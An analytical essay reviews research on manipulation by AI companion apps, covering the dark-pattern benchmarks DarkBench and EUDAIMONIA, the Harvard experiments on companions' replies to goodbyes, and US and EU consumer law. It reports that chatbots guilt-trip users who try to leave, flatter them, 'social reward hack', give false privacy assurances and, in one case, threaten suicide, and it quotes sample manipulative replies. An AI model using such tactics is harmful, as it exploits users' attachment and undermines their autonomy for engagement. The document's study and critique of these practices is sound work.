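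Elster suggests that adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the old options return, whereas learning tends to last. A user of a companion app could test this by spending a few weeks without it while making plans with other people. Zhao and colleagues came fairly close to such a test when they had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants, but their experiment involved few companion users and didn't measure whether people's underlying preferences had changed. Elster's idea also covers only some cases, because a companion can make friends seem tiring by comparison even when those friends are still available.

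A second difficulty is that people may be unable to judge some changes in advance. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a woman deciding whether to become a vampire. Her friends who have become vampires all say they love it, but she can't know what it is like until she becomes one, and by then she will have a vampire's preferences. Paul thinks some real choices, such as whether to have a child, are similar.

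Choosing an AI partner might be another such choice. Testimonials from happy users would then be of limited help, because the relationship may have changed the preferences they judge it by. But people can try a companion app for a week and delete it, while having a child is permanent. The greater danger may be that people start such a relationship without ever deciding to. The man downloads a game, talks to the captain for a few minutes a night, and a year later finds that he no longer wants to go out.

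Perhaps the test should be whether the person would endorse the change on reflection. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher Allen Wood, who similarly holds that manipulation disrupts the ways of choosing that people would endorse if they thought clearly and without error. This test would distinguish the jazz fan, who is glad of his friend's influence, from a shopper who wonders why he ever wanted so many silk shirts.

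But the influence that changes a person's preferences may also produce their endorsement of the change. A committed cult member will usually say, on reflection, that joining was the best thing he ever did. If a chatbot has taught a woman to value chatting over friendship, she will judge the change by her new values. Asking her beforehand is no better as a general rule. Plenty of teenagers who think poetry is boring would refuse to let a teacher change their minds, and many would later be glad the teacher did so anyway.

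In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposes looking at how a desire developed instead of at the result. Roughly, a desire is your own if you wouldn't have resisted its development had you been paying attention, and if the process didn't impair your ability to reflect. A student who learns that her teacher started with exciting books to get her hooked will probably laugh. The man might react differently if he learned that the captain's sad goodbyes had done best in a series of retention tests.

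Even this version can fail. Someone who is strongly attached may forgive almost anything, and people sometimes don't care how an influence worked. In the e-book experiment, few people changed their minds after learning which books were sponsored, though perhaps because a cheap book wasn't worth reconsidering.

A better test would combine an explanation of the process with time away from the product. The man could learn how the company chose the captain's messages, spend a month without her, and then decide whether he wants to go back. Grief might distort his answer at first, as it may have for Replika users after their partners' behavior changed, but the captain would not be influencing him while he decided.

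### Socioaffective alignment

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that developers can no longer treat a user's goals as fixed and simply build systems that serve them, because the user and the system influence each other over a long relationship. They define socioaffective alignment as how an AI system behaves within the "social and psychological ecosystem" it creates with its user. They also describe "social reward hacking," in which a system uses social cues to earn short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being.

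Kirk and colleagues identify three conflicts within the user. What makes him feel better tonight may be bad for him over a year. He may want help with his decisions but still want them to be his own. He may want an AI companion but also want to keep his human relationships. To judge how a system should handle these conflicts, they draw on a theory that lists three basic psychological needs: competence, autonomy (acting by one's own choice) and relatedness (connection with others).

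This approach is appealing because needs are probably harder to change than preferences. A chatbot might persuade the man that he no longer wants friends, but on this theory he would still need connection with others. The standard also explains what can be wrong with giving people exactly what they ask for. *Healthy AI relationships as a microcosm* calls unhealthy AI relationships a success in one sense, because the models are doing what people want, much as an endless social media feed does.

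But someone has to decide when a user's needs are unmet, and the user may disagree. If the man says he is happy with the captain and has never liked company, a system that keeps urging him to call his brother is paternalistic. The needs can also conflict. A housebound woman may get real comfort from a companion that she finds hard to stop using, and the theory doesn't specify how to weigh that comfort against her loss of autonomy. Developers would face a version of the problem Carroll and colleagues described, in which every objective either permits some unwanted influence or rules out some helpful influence.

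Needs are also hard to measure. If a company asks users whether they feel connected, a warm chatbot may raise their ratings without improving their lives. Kirk's own four-week trial suggests that warmth can increase attachment without any detectable benefit to well-being. A company that wanted to use needs as its standard would have to measure things outside the conversation, such as how much users sleep, how often they see other people and whether they can take a week off from the chatbot.

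Socioaffective alignment also concerns how a system behaves with its user, whereas Muldoon and Parke object to the business of selling intimacy to lonely people. The captain could encourage the man to see his friends, never make him feel guilty and respect all his decisions, and the company could still charge him more each month because it knew he couldn't bear to lose her.

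## Do dark-pattern frameworks fit a conversation?

When Harry Brignull began naming dark patterns in 2010, anyone could point to his examples on a screen. A "roach motel" is a service that is easy to join and hard to leave. "Confirmshaming" is a button that makes people insult themselves to turn down an offer, such as "No, I like paying full price." The ship captain's "You're leaving already?" works similarly, but a model rather than a designer wrote it, for one man at one moment, and the model may never write quite the same thing again.

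### From a list of tricks to a definition

Colin Gray and colleagues grouped the growing list of dark patterns into five strategies in *The Dark (Patterns) Side of UX Design* (2018). Nagging interrupts people repeatedly. Obstruction makes a task needlessly hard, and sneaking hides or delays important information. Interface interference makes one option more prominent than another. Forced action requires people to do something unwanted to get what they came for. Most of these strategies describe what a company does to its users rather than what a screen looks like, so they apply fairly easily to chatbots. For example, a companion chatbot that sends a user five unprompted messages during a meeting is nagging him.

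In *What Makes a Dark Pattern... Dark?* (2021), Arunesh Mathur, Mihir Kshirsagar and Jonathan Mayer asked why such designs are objectionable at all. They proposed four ways to judge a design:

- **Individual welfare:** it costs the user money, time, privacy or peace of mind.
- **Collective welfare:** it harms people in general, for example by weakening competition or trust.
- **Regulatory objectives:** it defeats the purpose of a law, such as a rule that people must freely consent to data collection.
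- **Individual autonomy:** it interferes with people's ability to make their own choices.

These can give different answers. If the captain made the man feel so guilty that he finally saw a dentist, she would have improved his welfare but interfered with his autonomy.

### Thirty-seven possible patterns

The Center for Democracy and Technology has made the most complete attempt to apply this work to chatbots. For *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026), Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria collected dark patterns that researchers had already identified on websites, in games and elsewhere, and kept those that could apply to a chatbot. They ended up with 37 patterns in five groups.

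| Group | An example from the report |
|---|---|
| Exploiting data and memory | Meta AI promised a tester that it "won't tell a soul" a secret, though company staff may have access to chats |
| Misleading information | Replika offers new users a companion "that truly cares" |
| Reducing autonomy to increase engagement | ChatGPT ended a reply with a teaser about what it could reveal next |
| False social and emotional connection | A companion discusses a film it says it watched |
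| Coercive monetization | Replika advertised that "millions" had met their AI soulmate, while smaller text put its total users at 10 million |

The method identifies possible patterns but doesn't measure how common they are. The examples come from news reports, other studies and the researchers' own test prompts, and some patterns had no example. Joshi and colleagues had not seen a chatbot company threaten to delete a user's stored memories unless the user paid, though they think one could. They also had no evidence that companies deliberately show ads to people at vulnerable moments.

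Some of the labels are applied very broadly. "Privacy Zuckering", named after Facebook's founder, is Brignull's name for getting people to share more than they meant to. Joshi and colleagues apply it to ChatGPT and Claude because both asked for room dimensions after a question about furniture. They accept that such questions can be helpful, and it is hard to see how a chatbot could recommend a sofa without knowing whether it would fit.

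### What five companion apps put on the screen

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines what companion apps do. The team listed more than 130 apps and chose the five with the most users among those that focus on simulating relationships with customizable characters: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025 a researcher followed a script through each app, signing up, using the free features, then buying and canceling a subscription, while the team recorded the whole process.

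Annotators then used a list of questions to review each part of the interface in the recordings. They checked whether anything important was missing, delayed, false, misleading or unclear. They also checked whether any choices were missing or restricted, whether one option was more prominent, and whether something distracted the user from choosing. An open question covered anything else. After a practice round that the whole team coded, two people coded each app separately, then compared and matched their entries.

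The annotators recorded 276 problems, of which 87 were with information, 100 with choices and 89 of other kinds. Each app had between 50 and 63 problems. They disagreed about 23 of the 276, mostly over whether ordinary marketing had become manipulative. One dispute was about a character who thanked the user for buying something.

The total counts sightings, so it can't show whether companion apps are worse than, for example, shopping apps. It also reveals little about conversation, because Rauh and colleagues concentrated on the interface. More than half of the problems with choices involved uneven presentation, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X. Brignull's old framework covers these without changes.

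Some of the sales tactics do use the relationship. Paradot told the user that her character was forming memories, then showed her an offer to upgrade when she tapped to read them. Replika's subscription screen showed the companion's avatar in the background. When the researcher wrote that she was going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character begged her not to go, while HiWaifu's made a slightly reproachful remark and walked away. These were single replies, so they don't show how chatbots usually respond when someone tries to leave.

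### Testing what models write

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was the first large attempt to measure dark patterns in the text that models produce. It used 660 prompts, some written by the researchers and the rest by language models, to try to provoke six kinds of behavior. Each of 14 models replied once to each prompt. Three models judged the replies, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were also among the models tested.

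On average, 48% of replies contained the dark pattern that the prompt was meant to provoke. The rate was 13% for sycophancy, 77% for trying to befriend the user and 79% for "sneaking", which here meant changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the prompts were designed to provoke dark patterns, so the 48% doesn't measure the share of ordinary chats that contain one. The categories also go well beyond Brignull's. One covers models that help a user spread misinformation, which is harmful but doesn't trick the user.

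Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used more realistic messages in *EUDAIMONIA*. They started from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and built a test from 322 real opening messages and 647 rewritten ones. They checked replies against nine rules, including rules against flattery, claiming human experiences, presenting the chatbot as a replacement for other people, and prolonging a conversation beyond what the user asked for.

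Results varied widely among the 26 models. Grok-4.7 had the lowest rate, breaking the rules in 13.8% of checks. Grok-3 had broken them in 67.3% only 19 months earlier. Claude Opus 5.5 broke them in 28.6%, and the open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen stayed at around 60%. Letting models reason for longer didn't help. When users seemed to be treating it as a person, even Grok-4.7 failed about half of the checks on whether it made clear that it was an AI.

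These rates don't describe everyday use either, because Huang and colleagues kept messages that had already led at least one older model to break a rule. Some rules are also strict, and a chatbot can fail by saying "we" in a way that implies it is human. Still, the fall in Grok's rate suggests that developers have a good deal of control over this behavior.

Another benchmark, *DarkPatterns-LLM* (2025), tested whether models can recognize manipulative text. Scores ranged from 65.2% to 89.7%, and the models were consistently weak at spotting text that undermines autonomy. *CompanionSafe* (2026) evaluates longer conversations with invented users, one of whom wants to leave.

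### What happens when someone says goodbye

The best evidence on leaving a conversation comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), a Harvard Business School working paper by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, who also worked on the 15-minute loneliness experiments. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of conversations, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5% to 23.2%, and longer conversations were more likely to have one. A goodbye gives the software advance notice that someone is leaving, which closing a browser tab does not.

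The researchers then tested six companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character, and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They did this 200 times per app. The paper's abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although the apps' replies were real and the user's side was simulated. Two people judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
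|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's main figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to about 31%. De Freitas and colleagues chose Flourish as a contrast because it is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Its score shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. But Flourish was only one app and differed from the others in several ways, so its score doesn't establish that the company's purpose was the reason.

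The study is limited by its use of simulated users, whose conversations were all new and very short. The results can't show how a character treats someone it has talked with for a year. For PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers also picked popular characters at random, some of which may have been possessive by design. But the short conversations do show that the behavior doesn't require a long relationship, so a new user could encounter it on the first day.

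The manipulative replies fell into six types. To test whether they work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or a manipulative one drawn from five of the six types. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Type of reply | What Jessie wrote | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time spent after goodbye | Messages sent |
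|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | She grabs the user's arm and says, "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
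| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care." | Not applicable | 16 seconds | 0.2 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages people sent after the "one more thing" reply. The increase is that large partly because hardly anyone wrote again after a neutral goodbye. Measured in time, the same reply gained Jessie about 82 seconds.

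Participants rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for "one more thing". Neither enjoyment nor guilt accounted for the extra engagement, though guilt might matter more with a companion someone has known for months. Anger was associated with writing more messages but not with staying longer, which fits people who stop to tell the chatbot off. The researchers didn't randomly assign these feelings, so the explanations are less certain than the effect itself.

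The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters, the person said again that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One participant reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough." Much of what a company would record as engagement was therefore people trying to leave politely.

In a second experiment with 1,160 adults, "One more thing" worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute chats. It made people more curious, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than people who got a neutral goodbye did.

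In the last experiment, 1,137 adults read one of Jessie's replies as if it came from an app by a fictional company. The clingy and coercive replies made people more inclined to quit the app and criticize it to others, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. On a 100-point scale, the intention to quit averaged 74 after the arm-grabbing reply and 46 after a neutral one. The "One more thing" reply did no better or worse than the neutral one on any of these measures, although people recognized it as more manipulative.

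This is worrying because the reply that kept people longest did the firm no measurable harm. Competition might lead companies to drop coercive replies, but it would give them little reason to drop the curiosity hook. But these were reactions to a single exchange with an imaginary company, and people might tire of a companion that has one more thing to say every night.

### When a model writes the pattern

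Shi and colleagues treat dark patterns enacted through conversation as a separate kind because a chatbot may answer the same goodbye differently depending on the character, the conversation and what it has stored about the user. A pre-ticked box is the same for every customer, so an investigator can show a court a screenshot of it.

Defenders of the existing framework can reply that the wording changes more than the tactic does. The two people who coded the farewell replies agreed almost perfectly on which were manipulative. The tactics also match the older strategies fairly well. "One more thing" withholds information to influence a choice, and ignoring a goodbye is a form of obstruction. De Freitas and colleagues compare saying goodbye to pressing the "close app" button, and a company that made that button hard to press would clearly be using a dark pattern.

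Users may find dark patterns harder to spot in conversation, because they come mixed with real help. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns at set points. Participants could flag manipulative replies, but 80% flagged none of those containing a dark pattern. Warnings shown when a pattern appeared reduced the rate at which people followed the chatbot's steering from 72% to 54%, but didn't lead them to flag more replies. People also overlook dark patterns on screens (Rauh and colleagues mention earlier research on "dark pattern blindness"), so this is probably a difference of degree.

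The evidence an investigator needs changes more. One bad reply could be a fluke, so the investigator has to send many messages and report a rate, as De Freitas and colleagues did. Personalization makes this harder. If the captain mentions the man's divorce only when the man tries to leave, a tester with a new account will never see it.

### Does a dark pattern need a designer?

Brignull's term "dark pattern" originally described designs meant to trick people. A model can learn to produce pleading messages without anyone planning it, so calling those messages a dark pattern may accuse a company of something it never meant to do.

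Mathur and colleagues had already dropped this requirement in the definition that Rauh and colleagues use. Under that definition, an interface is a dark pattern if it changes people's choices or the information they get in a way that benefits the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended. Joshi and colleagues also judge patterns from the user's side. They add that large differences between platforms suggest that design choices matter even when no one wrote the offending sentence. The gap between Flourish and PolyBuzz supports this claim.

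But if the definition doesn't require intent, any bad output can count as a dark pattern. Joshi and colleagues include hallucinations, which are false outputs presented with confidence. If a chatbot invents a train time, the user misses his train and the company gains nothing, so "mistake" seems a better word. Still requiring that the designer benefit would exclude most such cases but cover a chatbot's pleading reply to a goodbye, which brings the company more messages whether or not anyone planned it.

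### Harm spread over many messages

On Monday the captain asks how the man's day was. On Tuesday she remembers his sister's name, and on Wednesday she says nobody makes her laugh like he does. An annotator who saw any one of these messages would probably find nothing wrong with it. After a year of them, the man may have stopped calling his friends, and it may be impossible to trace that to any single message.

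Most of the methods described so far would miss this. Kran and colleagues judged one reply at a time, and Rauh and colleagues acknowledge that a short walk-through can't capture what emerges over a longer period. Huang and colleagues tested 229 longer conversations and found higher rates of rule-breaking, but these conversations were only two to five turns long.

The lack of a feature can also contribute to harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) points out that relationships with companions have no natural end, and describes Replika users who felt guilty about abandoning a companion by deleting or neglecting their account. By contrast, some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, grow up, find a partner and move away. If a companion never leaves, an annotator looking for dark patterns in the conversation has nothing to mark.

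The defenders answer that dark patterns have never been limited to single moments; nagging, for example, requires repetition. Games researchers have long criticized "playing by appointment", or rewarding players for returning at set times, and Rauh and colleagues found some form of it in all five apps. Joshi and colleagues accept that patterns which are harmless separately can become harmful together, for instance when a user wants an attachment and the company uses it to sell him things.

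In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) go further and propose a new category, "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships for the product's benefit. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion when they were between 18 and 25, and most also shared parts of their chats. The companions escalated the intimacy, asked users to take care of them and kept coaxing them to continue. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The sample is small and came largely from online communities, so it can't show how often these patterns occur. But the diaries and interviews covered whole relationships, which an audit of single replies can't do.

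The framework fits worst here. It has names for some patterns that develop over time, but an investigator still has to find a recurring feature, such as a streak or a reminder. If the harm comes from many kind remarks, each one different, changes in the man's life outside the app would be better evidence. Small effects could matter over time. If one hook at bedtime kept him in the app for an extra 82 seconds every night, he would lose about eight hours a year, though nobody has tested whether the effect lasts.

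### When users ask for it

Unlike hidden fees, which nobody wants, a companion that acts upset when the user leaves appeals to some people. Linky, for example, has a category of possessive and obsessive characters. Rauh and colleagues found that comments on humanlike features in app store reviews were more often favorable than not, though they read only a handful of such reviews per app. One reviewer praised Nomi for feeling "like a real person in real time." Treating all simulated affection as a dark pattern would therefore mean condemning what many customers came for.

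Defenders can answer much of this by asking who chose the behavior. Huang and colleagues treat their rules as defaults that an informed adult may override, for example by asking for role-play. Under this approach, "You're leaving already?" would be a dark pattern in an app that sends it to everyone, but not in a story where the man has asked the captain to be clingy. Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish features some users may welcome, such as playful role-play, from practices they think companies should always avoid, such as targeting people when they are vulnerable.

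Someone who asks for a behavior may not want all of its effects. The man might want the captain to sound sad when he leaves and still want to be asleep by midnight. The farewell experiments give this distinction some support, because the replies held people's attention even though they didn't enjoy it. But the participants were paid to talk to a character they hadn't chosen, so the result may not apply to someone who picked a jealous one.

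If he did pick the captain on purpose, and he loses sleep over her every night, the four ways of judging a dark pattern no longer agree. The design still fails the standard of individual welfare because it harms him for the company's benefit, but it meets the standard of autonomy because he is getting what he chose, unless the captain herself taught him to want it. The framework can describe this disagreement precisely, but it has no rule for which standard should take priority.

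## Does general consumer law already cover these practices?

One night a man tells his AI companion, who plays a ship's captain, that he is going to bed. She replies, "Please don't go yet. I get so lonely when you leave," and he stays another half hour. He is an adult who knows she is software, and he pays $15 a month for the app. The company kept the reply because it did well in a retention test.

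At least five legal tests could apply to this message, and only one comes from a law about AI. Two of the EU tests depend on a transactional decision, which is a consumer's decision about a product, such as whether to buy, keep or cancel it.

| Legal test | What it requires | Likely result for the captain's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Deception (US) | A claim or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and to affect a choice about the product | Weak, because he knows she is software |
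| Unfairness (US) | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Weak without proof of serious harm |
| Misleading practice (EU) | False or missing information that is likely to change a transactional decision | Weak, for the same reason as in the US |
| Aggressive practice (EU) | Harassment, coercion or undue influence that is likely to change a transactional decision | The closest fit, but untested |
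| Harmful manipulation (EU AI Act) | Manipulative techniques that distort behavior and are likely to cause significant harm | Weak for one night, stronger if harm builds up |

### The captain's plea under US law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive and unfair practices in almost every consumer business, and most states have a similar statute. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices about a product.

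The captain's claim to be lonely is presumably false, and the FTC has acted against fake affection before. In 2014 it accused JDI Dating, a British company, of using computer-generated profiles to send winks and messages to people with free accounts, who had to pay before they could reply. The company agreed to pay $616,165. But JDI's customers thought they were hearing from real people, and the man knows the captain isn't a real person, so the app's maker could argue that a reasonable adult would take the captain's loneliness as part of the story.

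The FTC would have a better case if the company had aimed the app at children, because the agency judges a practice aimed at a particular group by its effect on an ordinary member of that group. It could also argue that the company misled the man by omission, since he knows that the captain is software but not that her sadness did best in a retention test. That argument is uncertain because advertisers routinely test their slogans and don't have to disclose it.

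The claim must also be material. It clearly is if the captain pleads with the man when he says he will unsubscribe, as Nomi's character did with a researcher. If she only gets him to stay up late, a court might decide that he made no choice about the product, even though he used it more than he meant to.

Deception law works better on claims that people can check. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist and assured testers that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me." According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), the company now argues that its privacy policy lets it transfer users' data to a buyer. If the policy does allow this, the assurance was false, and most people would want to know that before confiding in a therapist.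 The company can point to its notices that characters are fictional, but a user has little reason to think that a promise of privacy is part of the fiction.

A practice can be unfair even if it involves no false statement. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, unless benefits to consumers or competition outweigh the injury. The main obstacle here is showing substantial injury, because the FTC's 1980 policy on unfairness focuses on lost money and risks to health or safety. Under that policy, emotional distress alone is ordinarily not enough.

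The same FTC policy does count small harms to large numbers of people. In the farewell experiments, the reply "Please don't leave, I need you!" kept people about 26 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. If a million users each received that reply once in a night, the extra time would total roughly 7,200 hours, but the FTC would still have to persuade a court that time spent with a companion is an injury. Evidence that such pleas made people lose sleep or become emotionally dependent would help a great deal, but none of the trials so far has tested this.

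The man could also have avoided the injury by closing the app. The FTC would answer that unfairness includes taking advantage of an obstacle to free choice, and a strong attachment might be one. The requirement that benefits not outweigh the injury is probably the easiest to meet, because only the benefit of the pleading itself counts, not that of companionship in general, and the wellness app Flourish let every simulated user leave without pleading with them to stay.

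The FTC has already applied the unfairness test to psychological harm from a product's design. In 2022 it alleged that Epic Games had acted unfairly by leaving live voice and text chat on by default in Fortnite, where strangers bullied and threatened children. Epic settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. Bullying by strangers is also a more obvious harm than a sad goodbye from an AI companion.

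### The same message under EU law

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading practices much as US deception law does. Its ban on aggressive practices fits the captain's plea better because it covers pressure as well as falsehood. Aggressive practices include undue influence, in which a trader exploits a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. A lender has this kind of power over a borrower who is behind on payments. No EU court seems to have decided whether a company can gain such power by making someone fond of a fictional captain.

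The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. The drafters evidently considered some guilt trips unacceptable even when aimed at sensible adults. But this ban covers only purchases, so it wouldn't apply to a captain character who begs the user to stay for another half hour.

Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, authorities normally judge a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that the average consumer can have cognitive biases, which makes it easier to argue that guilt trips work on ordinary people. When a practice foreseeably affects an identifiable group of vulnerable consumers in particular, authorities instead judge it by its effect on an average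 member of that group. The directive describes vulnerability in terms of infirmity, age and credulity, and a lonely 45-year-old man may not fit any of these categories.

Under another provision, authorities assessing pressure consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment. That provision might cover the captain's remark that everyone leaves, which drew on a note about the man's divorce. The company would have trouble claiming that it didn't know about the divorce, though it might reply that no employee had read the notes.

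The extra half hour must also count as a transactional decision. The directive's definition covers buying, paying for, keeping and giving up a product. The European Commission's 2021 guidance adds continuing to use a service, but courts don't have to follow it.

The EU's AI Act, whose bans took effect in February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Neither ban requires a transactional decision. According to the act's preamble, a company needn't have intended the harm, and the harm may accumulate over time, so a regulator could consider a year of pleading messages as a whole.

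Significant harm would be hard to prove. Kirk and colleagues detected no harm to well-being from a chatbot's warmth in their four-week trial. A regulator would probably need medical evidence about particular users, or a case in which a chatbot pleaded with someone in crisis. Loneliness also may not qualify as a social situation, since the preamble's examples are extreme poverty and membership of an ethnic or religious minority.

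### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the 2005 directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have yet to take positions on the proposal, and its rules would apply 12 months after entering into force.

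The proposed Digital Fairness Act would strengthen the case against the captain's plea. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the act would make the Commission's view of continued use binding law. The man's half hour would then be a transactional decision even if the app were free. The act would also ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and it would add ten digital practices to the blacklist. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that one of the ten is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision.

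A captain who pleads every time the man says goodnight arguably does that. It is less clear whether her words are part of an "interface", since the term more naturally suggests buttons and menus. The Commission itself could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for certain widespread violations.

The act also has a provision on addictive design that covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI. It mostly requires companies to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies have tested on them. She expects a repeat of what happened with cookie banners, which annoyed so many people that the annoyance was used as an argument for weakening privacy law.

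The Commission had considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that 58% of the people who supported EU action on addictive design in a public consultation wanted these features to be opt-in. These respondents chose to take part and already wanted new rules, so the figure is weak evidence of what the general public wants. Her objection seems stronger for companions than for autoplay, because someone who is attached to the captain may not want to change a setting that affects how she talks to him.

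The critics disagree about the new definition of a vulnerable consumer. Sibony and colleagues welcome it for recognizing that vulnerability can arise from a person's circumstances, not only from age or disability. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks it sets the threshold too high. The draft refers to a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment." A recent divorce might meet that standard, but the ordinary loneliness that leads many people to AI companions may not.

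Two further provisions concern personalization, and both are narrow. The first would ban ads targeted by profiling when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses sensitive data such as health information. If the captain recommended a sponsored herbal tea because the man had told her he couldn't sleep, the ad might be illegal even if it were clearly labeled. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the Commission's own impact assessment had favored a broader ban on personalized ads that exploit vulnerabilities, but the draft omits it.

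The second would ban personalized prices that are likely to cause harm when the trader is reasonably certain that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. A company that charged the man more because he couldn't bear to lose the captain might break this rule. But the company wouldn't have to collect data on whether he was vulnerable, so a careful one could avoid finding out.

### What regulators have done so far

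Public enforcement has mostly concerned children, privacy and advertising, not emotional pressure on adults. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It also asked how they make money from engagement and how they develop and approve characters. The agency issued the orders under its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose. It doesn't appear to have published any findings, but its earlier study of social media and video services began in December 2020 and didn't produce a report until September 2024.

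In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its advertising misled vulnerable people and that its design encouraged emotional dependence. Anyone can submit such a complaint, and the FTC doesn't have to act on it. No public case against Replika seems to have followed. On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed a separate investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* links it to AI safety concerns, including cyberattacks by AI agents, and doesn't mention companionship.

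Italy has gone further against Replika, using privacy law. Its data protection authority blocked the app from processing Italian users' data in February 2023 and fined its maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025. The authority found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data and no effective way to keep children out. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) concludes from this case that age verification is the most immediate test for companion companies. The fine shows that a general law can impose real costs on a companion company, but Luka could check ages, establish a lawful basis for using data, and still have Replika beg users to stay.

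US states have been more active than the FTC. In December 2025 a coalition of attorneys general wrote to chatbot makers including Replika, Nomi and Chai. According to the State of Connecticut, the coalition's demands included safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, which a regulator might also ask of a toymaker. A month later Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker, the first case of this kind by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

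Kentucky's complaint relies largely on general consumer-protection and privacy law. According to State AG Report, the state alleges that the company exposed children to sexual content and self-harm, misled parents about the risks, and collected children's data without verified parental consent. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) adds that the complaint challenges the chatbots' humanlike design. A ruling on that point would help show whether consumer law covers humanlike cues in themselves, but the bankruptcy makes one less likely, at least against this company.

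States have also sued OpenAI, so they evidently don't regard a product's marketing as a companion as a condition for using general law.

### Defective products and protected speech

The most important ruling so far came from a private lawsuit. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died after using Character.AI, sued the company in Florida, partly on the ground that its app was a defective product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas and expressions in its conversations. She also declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

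The captain's plea is expression, but the retention test that selected it is part of the design process. A lawyer for the man would challenge the test, and the company would respond that the plea is expression.

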